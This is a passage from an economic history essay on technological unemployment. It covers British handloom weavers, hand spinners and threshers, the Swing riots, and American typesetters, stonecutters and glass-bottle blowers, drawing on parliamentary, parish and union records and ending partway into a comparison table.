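In a debate in December 1837, Fielden presented a survey of 876 Manchester families whose 1,740 looms brought in about £332 a week, or less than four shillings a loom. Mark Phillips, a Manchester MP, answered with returns from the poor-law overseers. According to Hansard, the number of families out of work in one of the town's four districts had fallen from 275 in August to 76 in December. Both sets of figures could be accurate because the survey measured what people earned while working, while the overseers counted people with no work. A family working all day for four shillings a loom each week would appear in the survey but not in the returns. Phillips admitted that the distress was great, and blamed the American market.

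The commissioners who took over the inquiry were more critical, but Chapman judged that their findings confirmed every detail of Fielden's description, including the rags, straw beds and sixteen-hour days. They also found that it did not fit every weaver. Those whose work needed both strength and skill, or unusual skill, still earned 20 to 28 shillings a week, while the worst paid earned five or six. The Hammonds, early twentieth-century historians whom Acemoglu and Johnson cite, found support for such accounts in letters to the government from magistrates and local informants, some of them hostile to the weavers. The petitions therefore describe the poorest weavers fairly well, but not the average weaver. Piece rates, Wood's series and the letters from unsympathetic observers support the case for a general collapse without them.

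### How much the power loom explains

Britain had about 2,400 power looms and 212,000 hand weavers in 1813, and 14,150 power looms and 240,000 hand weavers in 1820. According to Allen, the power looms of those years worked at about the same speed as a good hand weaver, some 65 passes of the shuttle a minute after allowing for stoppages. Their advantage was that factories ran for 12 to 14 hours a day. A power loom running 78 hours a week would match about 1.6 hand weavers working 47.5 hours each, Allen's figure for their week. On that basis, the looms of 1813 could do the work of about 4,000 hand weavers, or 2 per cent of the total, and those of 1820 the work of about 23,000, or about 10 per cent.

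Weavers lost 165d between 1806 and 1830, 141d of it by 1820. A machine that could do a tenth of the work, and much less for most of the period, is unlikely to have caused most of that loss.

Even a few power looms can lower every weaver's pay if their cloth sets the market price, so the type of cloth they made is a better test of their effect than their number. Power looms first made coarse calico and later medium cloths for printing. Pay fell just as sharply at Bolton, where weavers made fine goods that, according to Schulze-Gaevernitz, no power loom could yet produce. The rate for one kind of cambric, a fine cotton, fell 30 per cent from 31s 6d in 1800 to 22s in 1810, before there were enough power looms to matter, and was 12s in 1820.

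The Colne family's earnings fell from 52 shillings in 1814 to 34 in 1815 and 27 in 1816. Factories could not have installed enough looms in two years to halve a family's income. The war with France ended in 1815, and trade was in turmoil. Weavers were already asking Parliament for a minimum wage by 1808, and in 1811 a Commons committee examined petitions from Manchester, Bolton and Paisley.

Overcrowding was one of three other forces at work before 1820. People could learn plain weaving quickly, a loom cost little, and high pay drew in farm workers, former spinners and, later, many Irish migrants. The number of weavers grew by 30 per cent between 1806 and 1820 while their pay more than halved. Phillips argued in 1837 that a minimum wage would fail because weavers short of work would be the first to offer to work for less, as one would expect in an overcrowded trade.

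War and foreign competition also hurt weavers. The War of 1812 with the United States threatened the supply of raw cotton. Peace helped spinners more than weavers, because British mills then sold yarn to the Continent, where German weavers with cheaper food turned it into cloth. Cunningham and Schulze-Gaevernitz both give these yarn exports as a main cause of the weavers' decline, and Schulze-Gaevernitz denies that the power loom began it. Chapman answers that harvests, taxes and the war were general hardships. Weavers suffered much more than other workers, and their depression deepened after the war ended, so some cause particular to their trade must have contributed, such as overcrowding or yarn exports.

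Low pay after 1815 also slowed the spread of power looms. Cunningham noticed that hand weaving had become so cheap that factory owners had little to gain from them. In Ulster linen, where a weaver cost about a shilling a day, handlooms lasted until after the famine of the 1840s had reduced the workforce and raised wages. Allen's profit calculations also show the effect of wages. At the high wages of 1800–14, a power loom used with a dressing machine, which stiffened the warp with flour before weaving, broke even at about 36 to 38 passes a minute. If weavers had earned only a labourer's wage, it would have needed about 64, a speed that looms reached around 1820. High pay during the boom therefore made the power loom worth developing.

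The power loom mattered much more from the 1820s. Owners installed looms fastest in 1824 and 1825, and by 1833 Britain had at least 100,000. At the speeds Allen gives for the 1820s and 1830s, they could do the work of roughly 190,000 to 250,000 hand weavers, about as many as then remained. A slump from 1825 to 1827 added to the damage. Perhaps half to three-quarters of weavers in east Lancashire had too little work or none, according to the Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'*, and over four days in April 1826 crowds went from mill to mill there breaking power looms. In 1827 the Select Committee on Emigration listed the change from hand-loom to power-loom among the causes of distress and called its progress "gradual but certain", in a report reprinted as *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers*.

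Comparing weavers' pay with labourers' helps to separate the effect of the boom ending from the harm done by the power loom. By Clark's figures, builders' helpers earned about 24d a day in the first decade of the nineteenth century and 28d in the 1830s, or about 143d and 168d for a six-day week. Weavers earned 68 per cent more than a helper in 1806 but less than half as much in 1830. Part of this fall was the loss of a premium that spinning machines had created and that new entrants would have eroded even without the power loom. The rest took weavers' pay far below that of any labourer, where it stayed.

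Crowding alone is a poor explanation for weavers' lasting low wages, because demand was growing fast. Britain imported 26 million pounds of raw cotton a year in the early 1790s and 300 million in the early 1830s. Hand weavers should have shared in that growth, as they had in the 1790s, and their pay should have recovered, but the growth went to power looms. Acemoglu and Johnson treat the weavers as a case of automation throughout, which is convincing for the 1820s and 1830s but doubtful for the years before, when Ricardo was changing his mind about machinery.

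### Why so many stayed

In 1831, after 25 years of falling pay, there were still about 240,000 handloom weavers. Most had few other jobs to go to. Cotton factories added only 36,000 workers between 1806 and 1820, and factory weaving employed just 11,000 people in 1820. Bythell found that weavers left the trade slowly until factory work expanded in the 1820s, and the new jobs mostly went to others. The first power-loom weavers were nearly all women, helped by children, and in 1824 the only men in most weaving sheds were the "dressers" who prepared the warps.

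Other trades were also closed to weavers. Maxwell told the Commons in 1835 that farming had too many hands and that unions in other trades turned weavers away to protect their own pay. Two years later Charles Hindley, another MP, complained that weavers who applied to factories for themselves or their families were refused work, while government agents were signing contracts to bring in farm labourers. Both men were arguing the weavers' case, but Bythell also describes slow movement out of weaving.

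Poverty made leaving harder. Chapman mentions weavers who could have switched to another cloth but did not, because they could not spare a few days to learn to weave it or find the 20 shillings to refit the loom. Twenty shillings was more than two weeks' average pay in 1820. Some weavers had also taken advances from their employers and could not leave until they had repaid them.

Some weavers may have stayed by choice. In *The Making of the English Working Class*, the historian E. P. Thompson described how families who left the loom gave up working together, talking and singing, and eating when they wanted to. To enter a mill was to become "a servant or a 'hand'". Chapman reports an older observation that hand weavers sold their cloth rather than their labour, which made them something like small businesspeople. In a mill they lost control over their hours, and Acemoglu and Johnson add that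 factory owners had agreed not to hire workers who quit a neighbour's mill. They quote the historians David Landes and Eric Hobsbawm, who both thought that weavers accepted lower pay to avoid these conditions.

A weaver in 1820 earned 25d a week less than a factory hand, but that gap would show how much weavers valued their independence only if they could choose between the two jobs, and most men could not get the better-paid one. Some of the gap also compensated for town life. Brown (1990), who analysed earnings in 1835, found that power-loom weavers needed substantial extra pay to make up for high rents and poor sanitation. Independence also shrank as pay fell. A member of Parliament could still say in 1837 that hand weavers chose their own hours, but a weaver who had to work fourteen hours a day to buy oatmeal had little choice. Thompson himself wrote that weavers resisted the power-loom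 sheds only until poverty broke them down. His account is strongest as a description of what people lost by entering factories, and it does less to explain why so many men stayed at the handloom when few sheds would hire them.

Once the trade began to shrink, the number of weavers fell faster than retirement alone can explain, from about 240,000 in 1831 to 53,000 in 1847. If weavers had retired after forty-year careers and no one had joined the trade, 144,000 would have remained. About 90,000 others must therefore have left for other work or died early. Thompson believed that many died, from natural causes or hardship, and that the trade disappeared with them. Other historians dispute both his dates and his explanation. The Open University article says that parish records in east Lancashire list many early deaths from the start of 1826, but that little archival research has tested the claim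 across the trade.

Parliament did almost nothing to help the weavers emigrate or to support those who stayed. The Emigration Committee proposed paying for weavers with small farms to go to the colonies, where they could at least grow food. The 1835 minimum wage bill failed after Poulett Thomson called it tyranny. In the same debate, another member pointed out that Parliament had just voted £20 million to West Indian slave owners and asked for the same sum for the weavers.

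### Skilled weavers, in Britain and in India

Some handloom weavers still earned 20 to 28 shillings around 1839, which shows that the power loom did not replace all hand work at once. Hand weaving lasted longest for fine or heavy cloth that needed skill. *'Deindustrialization' Revisited* (Harnetty, 1991) describes a similar debate about weavers in the Central Provinces of India between about 1800 and 1947. Some historians say that imports of British cloth ruined them. Others say that many survived by using cheap machine-spun yarn, moving to higher-value cloth and adopting better tools. In the Nimar district in the 1860s, English yarn cost a quarter as much as local yarn, which helped hand weavers compete, but trade figures show that handloom cloth still lost market share. Weaving castes also declined unevenly between the censuses of 1891 and 1901, years of famine. The Koshtis, a better-placed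 caste, declined by 3.7 per cent, while four poorer castes declined by 8.5 to 20 per cent. The censuses counted people by caste whether or not they still wove, so these figures are better evidence of who survived the famine than of who kept weaving.

### Households and children

A wage series records weavers individually, but weaving had been family work, and families shared the loss. In a 1989 article, John Lyons studied how Lancashire weaving households responded to falling pay. As Acemoglu and Johnson summarise it, women and children made up most of the early factory workforce. A factory weaver earned about 11 shillings a week in 1818, while the average hand weaver earned 8s 3d in 1820. A family with a daughter in the mill and a father at the handloom could have lived better than Wood's figure for the father suggests, and its members would appear in both the factory and handloom halves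 of his series. The father's authority and the family's way of working together were harder to replace than the lost income.

These choices also harmed children in ways that wage series don't record. Fielden reported that parents kept children away from Sunday school because they had no decent clothes, and Chapman found from the Scottish inquiry that many got no schooling at all. Jane Humphries, another historian whom Acemoglu and Johnson cite, documented a sharp rise in child labour among people born between 1791 and 1850, especially in factories and mines. Weavers' children were likely recruits. A child who went into a mill at nine earned a wage when the family needed it most, but lost the years in which other children learned to read or picked up a trade.

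## Hand spinners and threshers: evidence from parish surveys and riot records

Around 1770 Britain had about 700,000 hand spinners, nearly three times the peak number of cotton handloom weavers. The machines that started the weaving boom took the spinners' work away. Wages are a poor guide to what these women lost, because hardly anyone recorded how many hours they spent at the wheel. Historians rely instead on reports from travellers and parishes on whether local women could find work.

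### Paid work that fitted around other work

A hand spinner turned a wheel and used her fingers to draw out and twist wool, flax or cotton into yarn. Joyce Burnette, an economic historian, notes that it could take ten spinners to supply one handloom weaver. Men did not spin, so women and children made up most of the textile workforce. Like weavers, most spinners worked at home for a merchant who paid them by the piece. They often stopped spinning at harvest and worked hardest in winter, when there was little farm work for women.

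In the *British Academy Review* in 2018, Humphries and Schneider compared spinners' work to a zero-hours contract, since a spinner had work only when the merchant had fibre to give out. Spinning went on nearly everywhere, from the cloth districts of East Anglia and the West Country to remote uplands, so a woman could take it up wherever her husband or father had a job.

Estimates of how many people spun differ, partly because they count different things. Muldrew (2011), in *‘Th’ancient Distaff’ and ‘Whirling Spindle’*, estimated that probably over one million women and children were spinning in England by the mid-eighteenth century. Humphries and Schneider divided Britain's supply of fibre by what one spinner could process, and found that more than 500,000 full-time spinners might have been needed in 1750. The two figures would be about the same if the average spinner worked half of full-time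 hours. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of his 2026 article in *Past & Present*, prefers a figure of about 700,000 for 1770, or 8 per cent of Britain's population. On any of these counts, spinning was probably the largest source of work outside farming.

Historians also disagree about what spinners earned. Muldrew estimated that spinning could bring in over 30 per cent of a poorer household's income. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, object that much of his wage evidence comes from interested parties, such as a wool merchant who published a pamphlet in 1715. Muldrew had also taken a rate of 3d a pound from a document of 1588, but when they reread it they found rates of 1.4d and 2d. Their evidence, from account books, spinning schools and poor-relief records, suggests that pay was low and rose little before the machines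 arrived.

Allen, who argues that high wages prompted the inventions, says a strong young spinner could make about a pound of coarse yarn a day and earn 8d for it. Humphries and Schneider dispute this in *Wages at the Wheel*, drawing partly on records from spinning schools. Those schools taught beginners, so their records probably understate what an experienced woman could make.

The size of the loss depended on how much of a family's income came from spinning. A family that got 30 per cent of its income from spinning needed its other earnings to rise by 43 per cent to make up for losing that work. If spinning brought in only 15 per cent, a rise of 18 per cent would be enough.

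### What Young, Eden and the parishes reported

Schneider estimates that output per spinner rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. The number of spinners could have held steady only if people had bought a hundred times as much yarn. Cotton spinning was the easiest to mechanise and came first, followed by wool and flax. Workers attacked some of the machines in the 1770s. A 1780 booklet proposed taxing the machines, which Schneider thinks may be the earliest call for an automation tax. Parliament looked into the distress in Lancashire that year, but the government did nothing.

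Britain collected no unemployment statistics in these decades. Schneider instead went through more than 200 written sources for remarks about whether women could find work and what kind. An earlier working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), draws more than 2,200 observations from such material. Three surveys supply most of the pattern:

| Survey | Date | Places covered | What it says about women's work |
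|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur Young, a writer on farming | About 1770 | Stops on three tours of England, plus reports from correspondents | Widely available, with spinning in more than half the places |
| Frederick Eden, a writer on the poor | 1797 | Fewer places than Young | Little or only seasonal work in a handful of places |
| Replies to the royal commission on poor relief | 1834 | 1,563 parishes | Little or irregular work in 34 per cent, seasonal work in 19 per cent, none in 14 per cent |

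Some parishes fall into both the 34 per cent and the 19 per cent, so the share that reported some shortage, including those with no work at all, is between 48 and 67 per cent.

Young and the commissioners covered different places, so Schneider also compared the parishes that appear in both sources. Around 1770 women could find work in all of these parishes, more than 40 per cent had spinning, and only one reported that women's work was scarce or irregular. In 1834 none reported any spinning, half reported little or irregular work for women, and more than 20 per cent reported seasonal work. Because the parishes are the same, the change can't be due to Young having visited more prosperous places than those that wrote to the commissioners.

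Other differences between the two surveys remain. Young wrote down what interested him on the road, while the commissioners asked parishes directly about women's work, and people report more shortages of work when asked about them. Shortages in 1834 were also more common than spinning had been in Young's account, probably because Young missed spinning in some of these places and women there had lost other work as well.

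The 2023 paper dates the first effects on women to the 1780s, but Eden found few places short of work in his 1797 survey. Machines reached wool and flax later than cotton, which may explain the delay, but only the last of the three surveys shows a widespread shortage of work.

The best evidence that spinning machines caused much of it is that a number of parishes said so, although the commissioners had not asked about spinning. According to Humphries and Schneider, some answered questions about work for women and children with nostalgic recollections of the spinning wheel and how it had kept families out of poverty.

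### Why the factories replaced so few jobs

In the 1851 census, less than 1 per cent of the British population worked in the factory jobs that the new machines had created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Relative to population, factories therefore offered women and girls fewer than one job for every sixteen that hand spinning had provided. Schneider concludes that about 7.5 per cent of the population would have had to find some other kind of work. Even if former spinners had taken all 126,000 cotton factory jobs of 1820, more than four in five of them would have been left without one.

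Many spinners lived too far from the mills to take the few jobs there were. Early mills stood beside rivers, often in isolated valleys in the Peak District and Lancashire, and with steam power they later moved into northern towns. A woman in Suffolk could not work in one without moving her household. The mills employed many women and children but few men, so a farm labourer who moved his family might find work for everyone except himself. Many owners avoided the problem by taking on pauper apprentices, orphans who had no family to bring.

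The mule, one of the three main spinning machines, also moved spinning work from women to men. *The Creation of a Gendered Division of Labor in Mule Spinning* (2024) traces this change in the records of Samuel Oldknow, an early maker of fine cottons, from 1788 to 1792, when workers still drove the mule by hand. It finds that physical strength was the main factor in who got the job.

The women who did get factory jobs probably earned more. Humphries and Schneider estimate that factory pay in the 1790s was about twice what hand spinners had averaged over the century, though factory conditions were often unhealthy.

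### Whether spinners moved into weaving or left by choice

Many economic historians, including Joel Mokyr, doubt that machines have ever caused job losses on this scale. One reason for doubt is the weaving boom, but even if all 240,000 handloom weavers of 1820 had been former spinners, weaving would have absorbed only about a third of the 700,000. Humphries and Schneider add that the new work went to men in the northern textile districts. The boom may have temporarily helped spinners whose husbands or sons became weavers, but it did not help widows in Essex.

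Humphries and Schneider (2021), in *Gender Equality, Growth, and How a Technological Trap Destroyed Female Work*, argue that hand spinning collapsed before men's earnings rose substantially. They use this timing to dispute the usual account, in which women chose to give up paid work because men's wages rose in the nineteenth century and families could afford for wives to stay at home and children to go to school. Families came to depend on a man's wage before it could support them, and many turned to poor relief.

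Pay for hand spinning also suggests that women did not give it up by choice. If they had left because they preferred housework, merchants short of spinners would have had to raise the piece rate, but Burnette reports that pay fell. Parishes also complained in 1834 that women had no work, which suggests that the women wanted it.

Choice may explain more of what happened after men's wages rose. Schneider suggests that the loss of spinning helped create the family with a single male earner, and notes that women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s. The timing supports the link to the single-earner family. But hand spinning's decline was over by the 1830s, so it cannot alone explain why so few women had paid work a century later. Other historians stress institutions that kept women out of better jobs.

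### What a parish reply leaves out

The survey replies describe parishes and don't track individuals. A woman who was 30 in 1780 would have been 84 in 1834, so few of the women without work in the later survey had ever lost a spinning job to a machine. Most were the daughters and granddaughters of spinners and reached working age after the trade had gone. The replies are therefore good evidence that nothing replaced spinning for two generations, but much weaker evidence about the women who were spinning in the 1770s and 1780s. Some of them may have spun wool for years after cotton spinning went to the mills, and others may have taken more farm work or gone hungry.

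The replies also come from about one parish in seven in England and Wales. Parishes with high relief spending had the most reason to answer, and each writer could interpret "little" and "irregular" differently. Schneider says the sources cannot show exactly how many women the machines left unemployed. He calls the loss of hand spinning the largest case of technological unemployment anyone has examined, meaning a shortage of work across much of Britain that lasted until at least the 1830s. That description is fair if "unemployment" includes underemployment, since few women had relied on spinning alone.

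The surveys also cannot show what the 1830s would have been like without spinning machines. Britain's population almost doubled between 1770 and 1831, so more people competed for village work. Enclosure, the conversion of common land into private farms, took away the grazing land many families had used to keep a cow or a few sheep. Humphries and Schneider say that demand for labour on grain farms fell at the same time as spinning disappeared. Each of these changes would have left some women short of work even without the jenny. A researcher could separate their effects from that of the machines by checking whether work was scarcer in 1834 in parishes that had depended on spinning than in others with similar farms and population growth. Young's notes are only a rough guide to which parishes had depended on spinning.

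### Threshing through the winter

Parishes also told the commissioners how many male labourers were out of work in summer and in winter, and here the machine involved was the threshing machine. Men had threshed by hand in barns, beating the harvested grain with a flail, a jointed stick swung overhead, to separate it from its husk. They did this after the harvest, when the fields needed few hands. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) cites an estimate that threshing supplied up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. One Canterbury landowner said that the 23 barns in his parish, which had no machines, gave at least 15 men work until May.

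Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786. Early models were expensive and broke down often, and farmers did not buy many until after 1810. Surveys of English farming from the 1790s and 1810s give enough detail to calculate the grain threshed per worker for 28 machines. Horse-powered machines threshed about five times as much per worker as a man with a flail, and water-powered ones more than ten times as much, although the second figure comes from only three machines. Hand-powered machines saved no labour. Horses, women and boys did much of the remaining work, so the machine created no better-paid job for the men it replaced.

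Caprettini and Voth compared the commission's unemployment figures with their own record of where the machines were. The appendix to an earlier version of *Rage against the machines* shows that, across 574 parishes, unemployment averaged 5.5 percentage points higher in winter than in summer, and that this difference was about two points wider for each machine on record. Winter unemployment averaged about 13 per cent. Summer unemployment was no higher where there were machines, as one would expect if lost threshing was the cause. Their article gives winter unemployment as 7.6 per cent where machines had spread and 5.5 per cent elsewhere, but these figures are really the difference between winter and summer.

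Two percentage points is a small effect for a machine that threatened up to half of a man's winter income. In a parish with 50 labourers, it means one more man out of work. But the commissioners asked about labourers "generally out of employment", and a man whose work had fallen from six days a week to two might not have counted.

### The Swing riots

In August 1830 labourers began rioting in Kent. By the end of 1832 there had been more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, including arson, looting, threatening letters and attacks on local authorities and machines. The unrest became known as the Captain Swing riots, after the invented name signed on many of the letters. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army put down the rising and the courts passed 252 death sentences, though the government commuted most of them.

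Caprettini and Voth investigated whether threshing machines caused the unrest. No one had counted the machines, so they searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements that mentioned one, usually in the sale of a farm. They found 549 advertisements, covering 466 parishes, and added the machines named in the farming surveys. They matched these with a list of riots that local historians had compiled from court records and newspapers. Of 9,674 parishes in England and Wales, about 5 per cent had a machine on record. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of these parishes and 13.6 per cent of the rest.

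That gap does not prove that the machines were responsible. Farmers may have avoided buying them where labourers were already angry, which would hide part of the effect, or some third factor may have encouraged both machines and riots. The study therefore compares parishes by soil, which influenced how many machines they had and is assumed not to have affected riots in any other way. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh at a profit, and English farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. A parish entirely on clay had about 0.034 fewer recorded machines than one with none, and 0.218 fewer riots. If the assumption holds, each machine caused about 6.4 riots (0.218 ÷ 0.034).

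That is a very large effect when the average parish had 0.3 riots, and it is sixteen times the estimate from a simple comparison of parishes with and without machines. Much of it probably comes from machines missing from the records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised one in only 36 of them. If the records caught about one machine in nine everywhere, each recorded machine represents nine real ones, and the effect of a single machine falls to about 0.7 riots, which is still large but much more plausible.

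The method assumes that soil was linked to unrest only through threshing machines. Caprettini and Voth show that clay parishes did not differ from others in earlier riots, population density, occupations or spending on the poor. They calculate that about three-quarters of the association between soil and riots would have to come from something other than machines before the effect of machines could no longer be distinguished from zero. The evidence that machines led to more riots is convincing, but the size of the effect is less certain, because comparing only parishes within the same county lowers the estimate from about 6.4 to 4.4 riots per recorded machine.

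Labourers with other options rioted less. In the half of parishes farther from 15 manufacturing towns, each recorded machine was associated with about 0.5 additional riots, compared with a little under 0.2 in the nearer half. The association was also about three times as strong where landowners had enclosed more of the commons. Both results are only suggestive, because the soil method does not work well on half the sample. The pattern still fits the spinners' experience, since new factory work mainly helped those who lived near it.

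### What riots can and cannot measure

The riots show that labourers minded the machines enough to risk hanging, which an employment survey could not show. Their anger also spread beyond the machines. Only about one incident in six was an attack on a threshing machine, and three-quarters of the additional unrest in parishes with machines took other forms, such as arson.

But riot counts don't measure how many weeks' wages threshers lost, or whether they ever got them back, because people do not riot in proportion to their losses. A poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium helped to start the unrest in 1830, and it spread from village to village, so parishes near the first riot saw more of it. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared it to a wildfire, which needs dry wood as well as a match. The machines helped create the conditions for unrest.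 Some threshers may have kept their winter work a little longer by rioting. A 2017 discussion paper by Voth and Caprettini, with the same title as the 2020 article, reported that farmers in areas with riots were slower to adopt new technology for decades, but the 2020 article does not repeat the claim.

Spinners lost a larger source of work than threshers did, but they appear far less in the records of unrest, partly because the machines that replaced them were far away. A threshing machine stood in a barn in the labourer's own parish, and he knew the farmer who had bought it. The mills that took a Suffolk woman's spinning were 200 miles away, and she found out only when the merchant stopped bringing wool.

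## Typesetters, bottle blowers and cigar makers: evidence from union records and follow-up surveys

American printers, stonecutters and glass-bottle blowers belonged to national unions that published wage scales, membership figures and convention proceedings, whereas no organisation kept count of spinners and threshers. Barnett's *Chapters on Machinery and Labor* (1926) used the union records to estimate how many skilled workers a new machine could replace in each trade, how many it did replace, and how the rest fared.

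Barnett, an American economist, studied the "displacement of skill", by which he meant losing the chance to sell a skill at the price it would have fetched without the machine. In 1905 a bottle blower earned about $7 a day, and an unskilled labourer earned between a quarter and a third of that. A blower who took a labouring job the day after he was dismissed was never unemployed, but he earned about $5 a day less.

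### Setting type by hand and by machine

To set a page by hand, a compositor picked metal letters one at a time from a case of small boxes, lined them up in a hand-held tray, and spaced out each line until it filled the column. After printing, he put every letter back in its box. The craft had barely changed since the sixteenth century. The Linotype, which the New York Tribune began using in 1886, had a keyboard on which each key released a small brass mould for one letter. When the line was full, the machine cast it as a single strip of metal and returned the moulds to their places. Printers melted the strips down after use, so nobody had to sort type.

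Printers measured output in ems, an em being a square with sides as long as the type is high. A hand compositor averaged no more than 1,000 ems an hour, and a Linotype operator set 4,000 to 6,000. Barnett used these rates to work out how many hand compositors it would have taken to do what the machines were doing at the start of 1904:

- About 7,500 machines, each matching four hand compositors, could do the work of 30,000.
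- Many offices ran two or three shifts, with about 1.5 operators to a machine, which raises the figure to 45,000.
- Operators worked about eight hours a day and hand compositors had worked about ten, which lowers it by a fifth to 36,000.

By the same figures, there were about 11,250 operators. If every operator had once set type by hand and the amount of printing had stayed the same, nearly 25,000 other compositors would have lost their work.

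The actual loss was much smaller. The best early count comes from fifteen New York offices in 1895. After they installed 293 Linotypes, the number of printers fell 36 per cent, from 1,512 to 968, or fewer than two printers for each machine. Before the machines came, the offices had also employed 396 substitutes, men without regular places. Barnett's 36 per cent leaves them out, so it probably understates the loss among those with the least secure work.

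One reason for the gap is that most of the new operators were compositors already working in the same offices, and they were still slow, at 3,445 ems an hour. Cheap typesetting also created work almost at once, because newspapers stopped buying columns of ready-cast news from outside suppliers and editors threw away typeset stories more freely.

After 1896, newspapers competed by adding pages, which helped printers a great deal. If publishers had cut the price of their papers and sold more copies, the extra work would have gone to the pressroom, because a page needs setting only once however many copies are printed. According to Barnett, growing demand from 1897 more than made up for the labour the machine saved. Printers and publishers generally agreed that the newspapers that had mechanised around 1895 employed as many printers by 1900 as they had before.

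### How the printers claimed the machine

The International Typographical Union settled its policy while fewer than 100 Linotypes were running, most of them as trials. In 1888 its convention recommended that local unions accept typesetting machines and try to have members operate them at hand compositors' pay. A year later the union made a binding rule that only "practical printers" could run them. Some members did not want to use the machines at first, and the 1890 convention urged them to learn.

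The union made it easy for employers to comply. Local unions agreed to "learners' scales", which let employers pay compositors less for the weeks when they were still slow at the keyboard. Some of the larger locals bought or rented machines so members could practise. There was almost no open opposition, and the national officers, who had to approve any strike, discouraged the few small locals that wanted to hold out.

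The officers also advised against competing with the machine on price. In 1894 the union's president, Prescott, told members that hand rates would have to fall by 40 to 60 per cent to keep the Linotype out, and that at those rates a man could live better in almost any unskilled job. Some displaced compositors competed anyway. They formed partnerships that sold ready-set type to publishers below the union rate, or published small newspapers together and relied on local sympathy to make a living.

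Union members wanted to keep the Linotype for displaced men, because young people learned it much faster, so the union limited apprentices' use of it. From 1894 an apprentice could work on the machine only in the last six weeks of his training, and until 1903 the union let employers use almost none of the type apprentices set on it. The Linotype itself also reduced the number of apprentices. Employers had taken on too many boys because plain text was easy to learn to set and boys were cheap, and once the machine set the plain text this was no longer profitable.

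Samuel Gompers, president of the American Federation of Labor, said the printers escaped disaster because their union was strong. Barnett thought this was only part of the explanation. The union controlled most of the large newspapers, and publishers feared boycotts. But non-union offices, which could hire anyone, also put printers on the machines, and so did employers in other countries. Employers in several American cities tried unskilled operators and gave up.

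The reason was the cost of the machine. Interest, rent, power and repairs were about the same each day whether the operator was fast or slow. Suppose these cost $3 a day, a printer earns $4 and sets 32,000 ems, and an untrained operator earns $2 and sets 20,000. The printer's work costs about 22 cents per 1,000 ems and the untrained operator's costs 25 cents, although the printer's wage is twice as high. A compositor could also use nearly everything he knew on the Linotype, except where the letters lay in the case, whereas copyists had needed to learn a new craft to work for a printer.

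### Same pay, shorter day

In 1891 a New York compositor earned 40 cents for every 1,000 ems, or $4 for a ten-hour day at the average speed. In 1904 a Linotype operator there earned at least $24 for a 48-hour week, the same $4 a day. Across the ten largest cities, Barnett found that daily pay was about the same and hourly pay about a fifth higher. Many operators earned more than the union minimum, which few hand compositors had done. Their work was also steadier, though they found it far more exhausting.

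Their pay rose much less than their output. In New York, the labour cost of setting 1,000 ems fell from 40 cents to 12.5 cents when an operator set 4,000 ems an hour. Competition forced printers to pass much of the saving on to customers. In 1896 a trade journal complained that probably not one printing firm in ten made more profit with the machines than it had when setting all its type by hand.

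These wages are for printers who stayed in the trade. Those who lost out were mostly older men who had specialised in setting plain text and could not run a machine fast enough. Some moved to small towns that still set type by hand, and others left the trade, though Barnett gave no figure for how many left for good. From 1894 to 1896 many printers could find no work, partly because of a general business depression. In October 1893, before most offices had machines, a fifth of the members of the separate German-language printers' union were already unemployed. The main union paid no unemployment benefit and shared out work instead, in several cities by limiting members to five days a week.

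### Stonecutters and bottle blowers

The stonecutters' union, by contrast, resisted the planer, a machine that drew a block of stone past a cutting edge. By 1915 an improved planer could do as much as ten men with hammer and chisel on the work that suited it best. In Chicago the local union limited the planers' hours, then demanded a quota of hand cutters for each machine, and in June 1899 stopped every planer in the city. Over $100,000 worth of machinery stood idle until the building strike of 1900. Other locals tried to keep out stone that planers had cut elsewhere. Employers responded by setting up rival unions that accepted the machines, and in 1908 the national union dropped all its rules on planers.

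By 1915 planers and other new tools had probably pushed half of the 20,000 to 25,000 stonecutters out of the trade. In Chicago the price of cut limestone fell from $1.85 a cubic foot in the late 1880s to about $1.12 in 1913, but builders did not use more stone, because concrete and terracotta were getting cheaper too. Barnett thought the union might have won more of the machine jobs for its members if it had asked only for those. That would have made little difference, since there was only about one planer operator for every ten stonecutters nationwide.

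Stonecutters who kept their jobs lost little pay. Planing machines could not cut granite, so granite cutters make a useful comparison. Between 1895 and 1907, granite cutters' hourly pay rose 27 per cent and stonecutters' rose 26 per cent. Bricklayers, whose union was stronger, gained 42 per cent. Immigrants who had learned the craft abroad had always filled many stonecutting jobs, and fewer came once there was less work. Some of the fall in the number of stonecutters therefore happened without dismissals, though unemployment was severe from 1910 to 1915.

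The first machine that glass-bottle blowers faced did them little harm, but the second ruined their trade. The first, a semi-automatic machine that spread from 1898, pressed and blew wide-mouthed jars but still needed skilled men to gather the molten glass and work the press. By 1905 the 250 machines in use could do the work of about 1,500 hand blowers, yet the number of hand blowers rose from about 6,000 in 1897 to 9,000. Americans were buying many more bottles of every kind, mostly for reasons unrelated to the machine, and blowers of wide-mouthed ware moved to other bottles. Blowers who switched to machine work at first earned perhaps half their old pay, but by 1905 skilled machine workers earned as much as hand blowers.

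The Owens machine, which drew glass from the tank by suction, needed only attendants. In 1906 its maker put the labour cost of a gross (144) of pint beer bottles at 10 cents, compared with $1.47 by hand. By 1917 there were 200 of these machines, and each could replace 54 hand blowers. Bottle production had doubled since 1905, but the number of skilled workers had fallen from 10,000 to 4,000, of whom only 2,000 still blew by hand. The job losses came in two waves, from 1907 to 1909 and from 1913 to 1917, as engineers adapted the machine to new types of bottle.

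No union policy could have prevented this. In 1898 the blowers had tried to undercut an earlier machine by agreeing to make fruit jars for 45 per cent less, but the manufacturer they had hoped to satisfy installed machines a year later. In 1909 the union collected 6 per cent of working members' earnings and paid unemployed married men $7 a week, about what a blower had earned in a day. It never seriously tried to claim jobs on the Owens machine, which were few and paid 20 cents an hour.

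A blower still at work in 1924 earned about $7 a day, the same as in 1907. Union wage rates in general more than doubled over that period, rising by about 27 per cent between 1907 and 1917 and by about 80 per cent more by 1924. Hand blowers had earned more than most craftsmen before the machine came, but by 1924 they had lost nearly all of that advantage.

### Why the outcomes differed

| Machine | Hand workers one operator could match | Demand for the product | Who ran it | Skilled jobs |
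|---|---|---|---|---|
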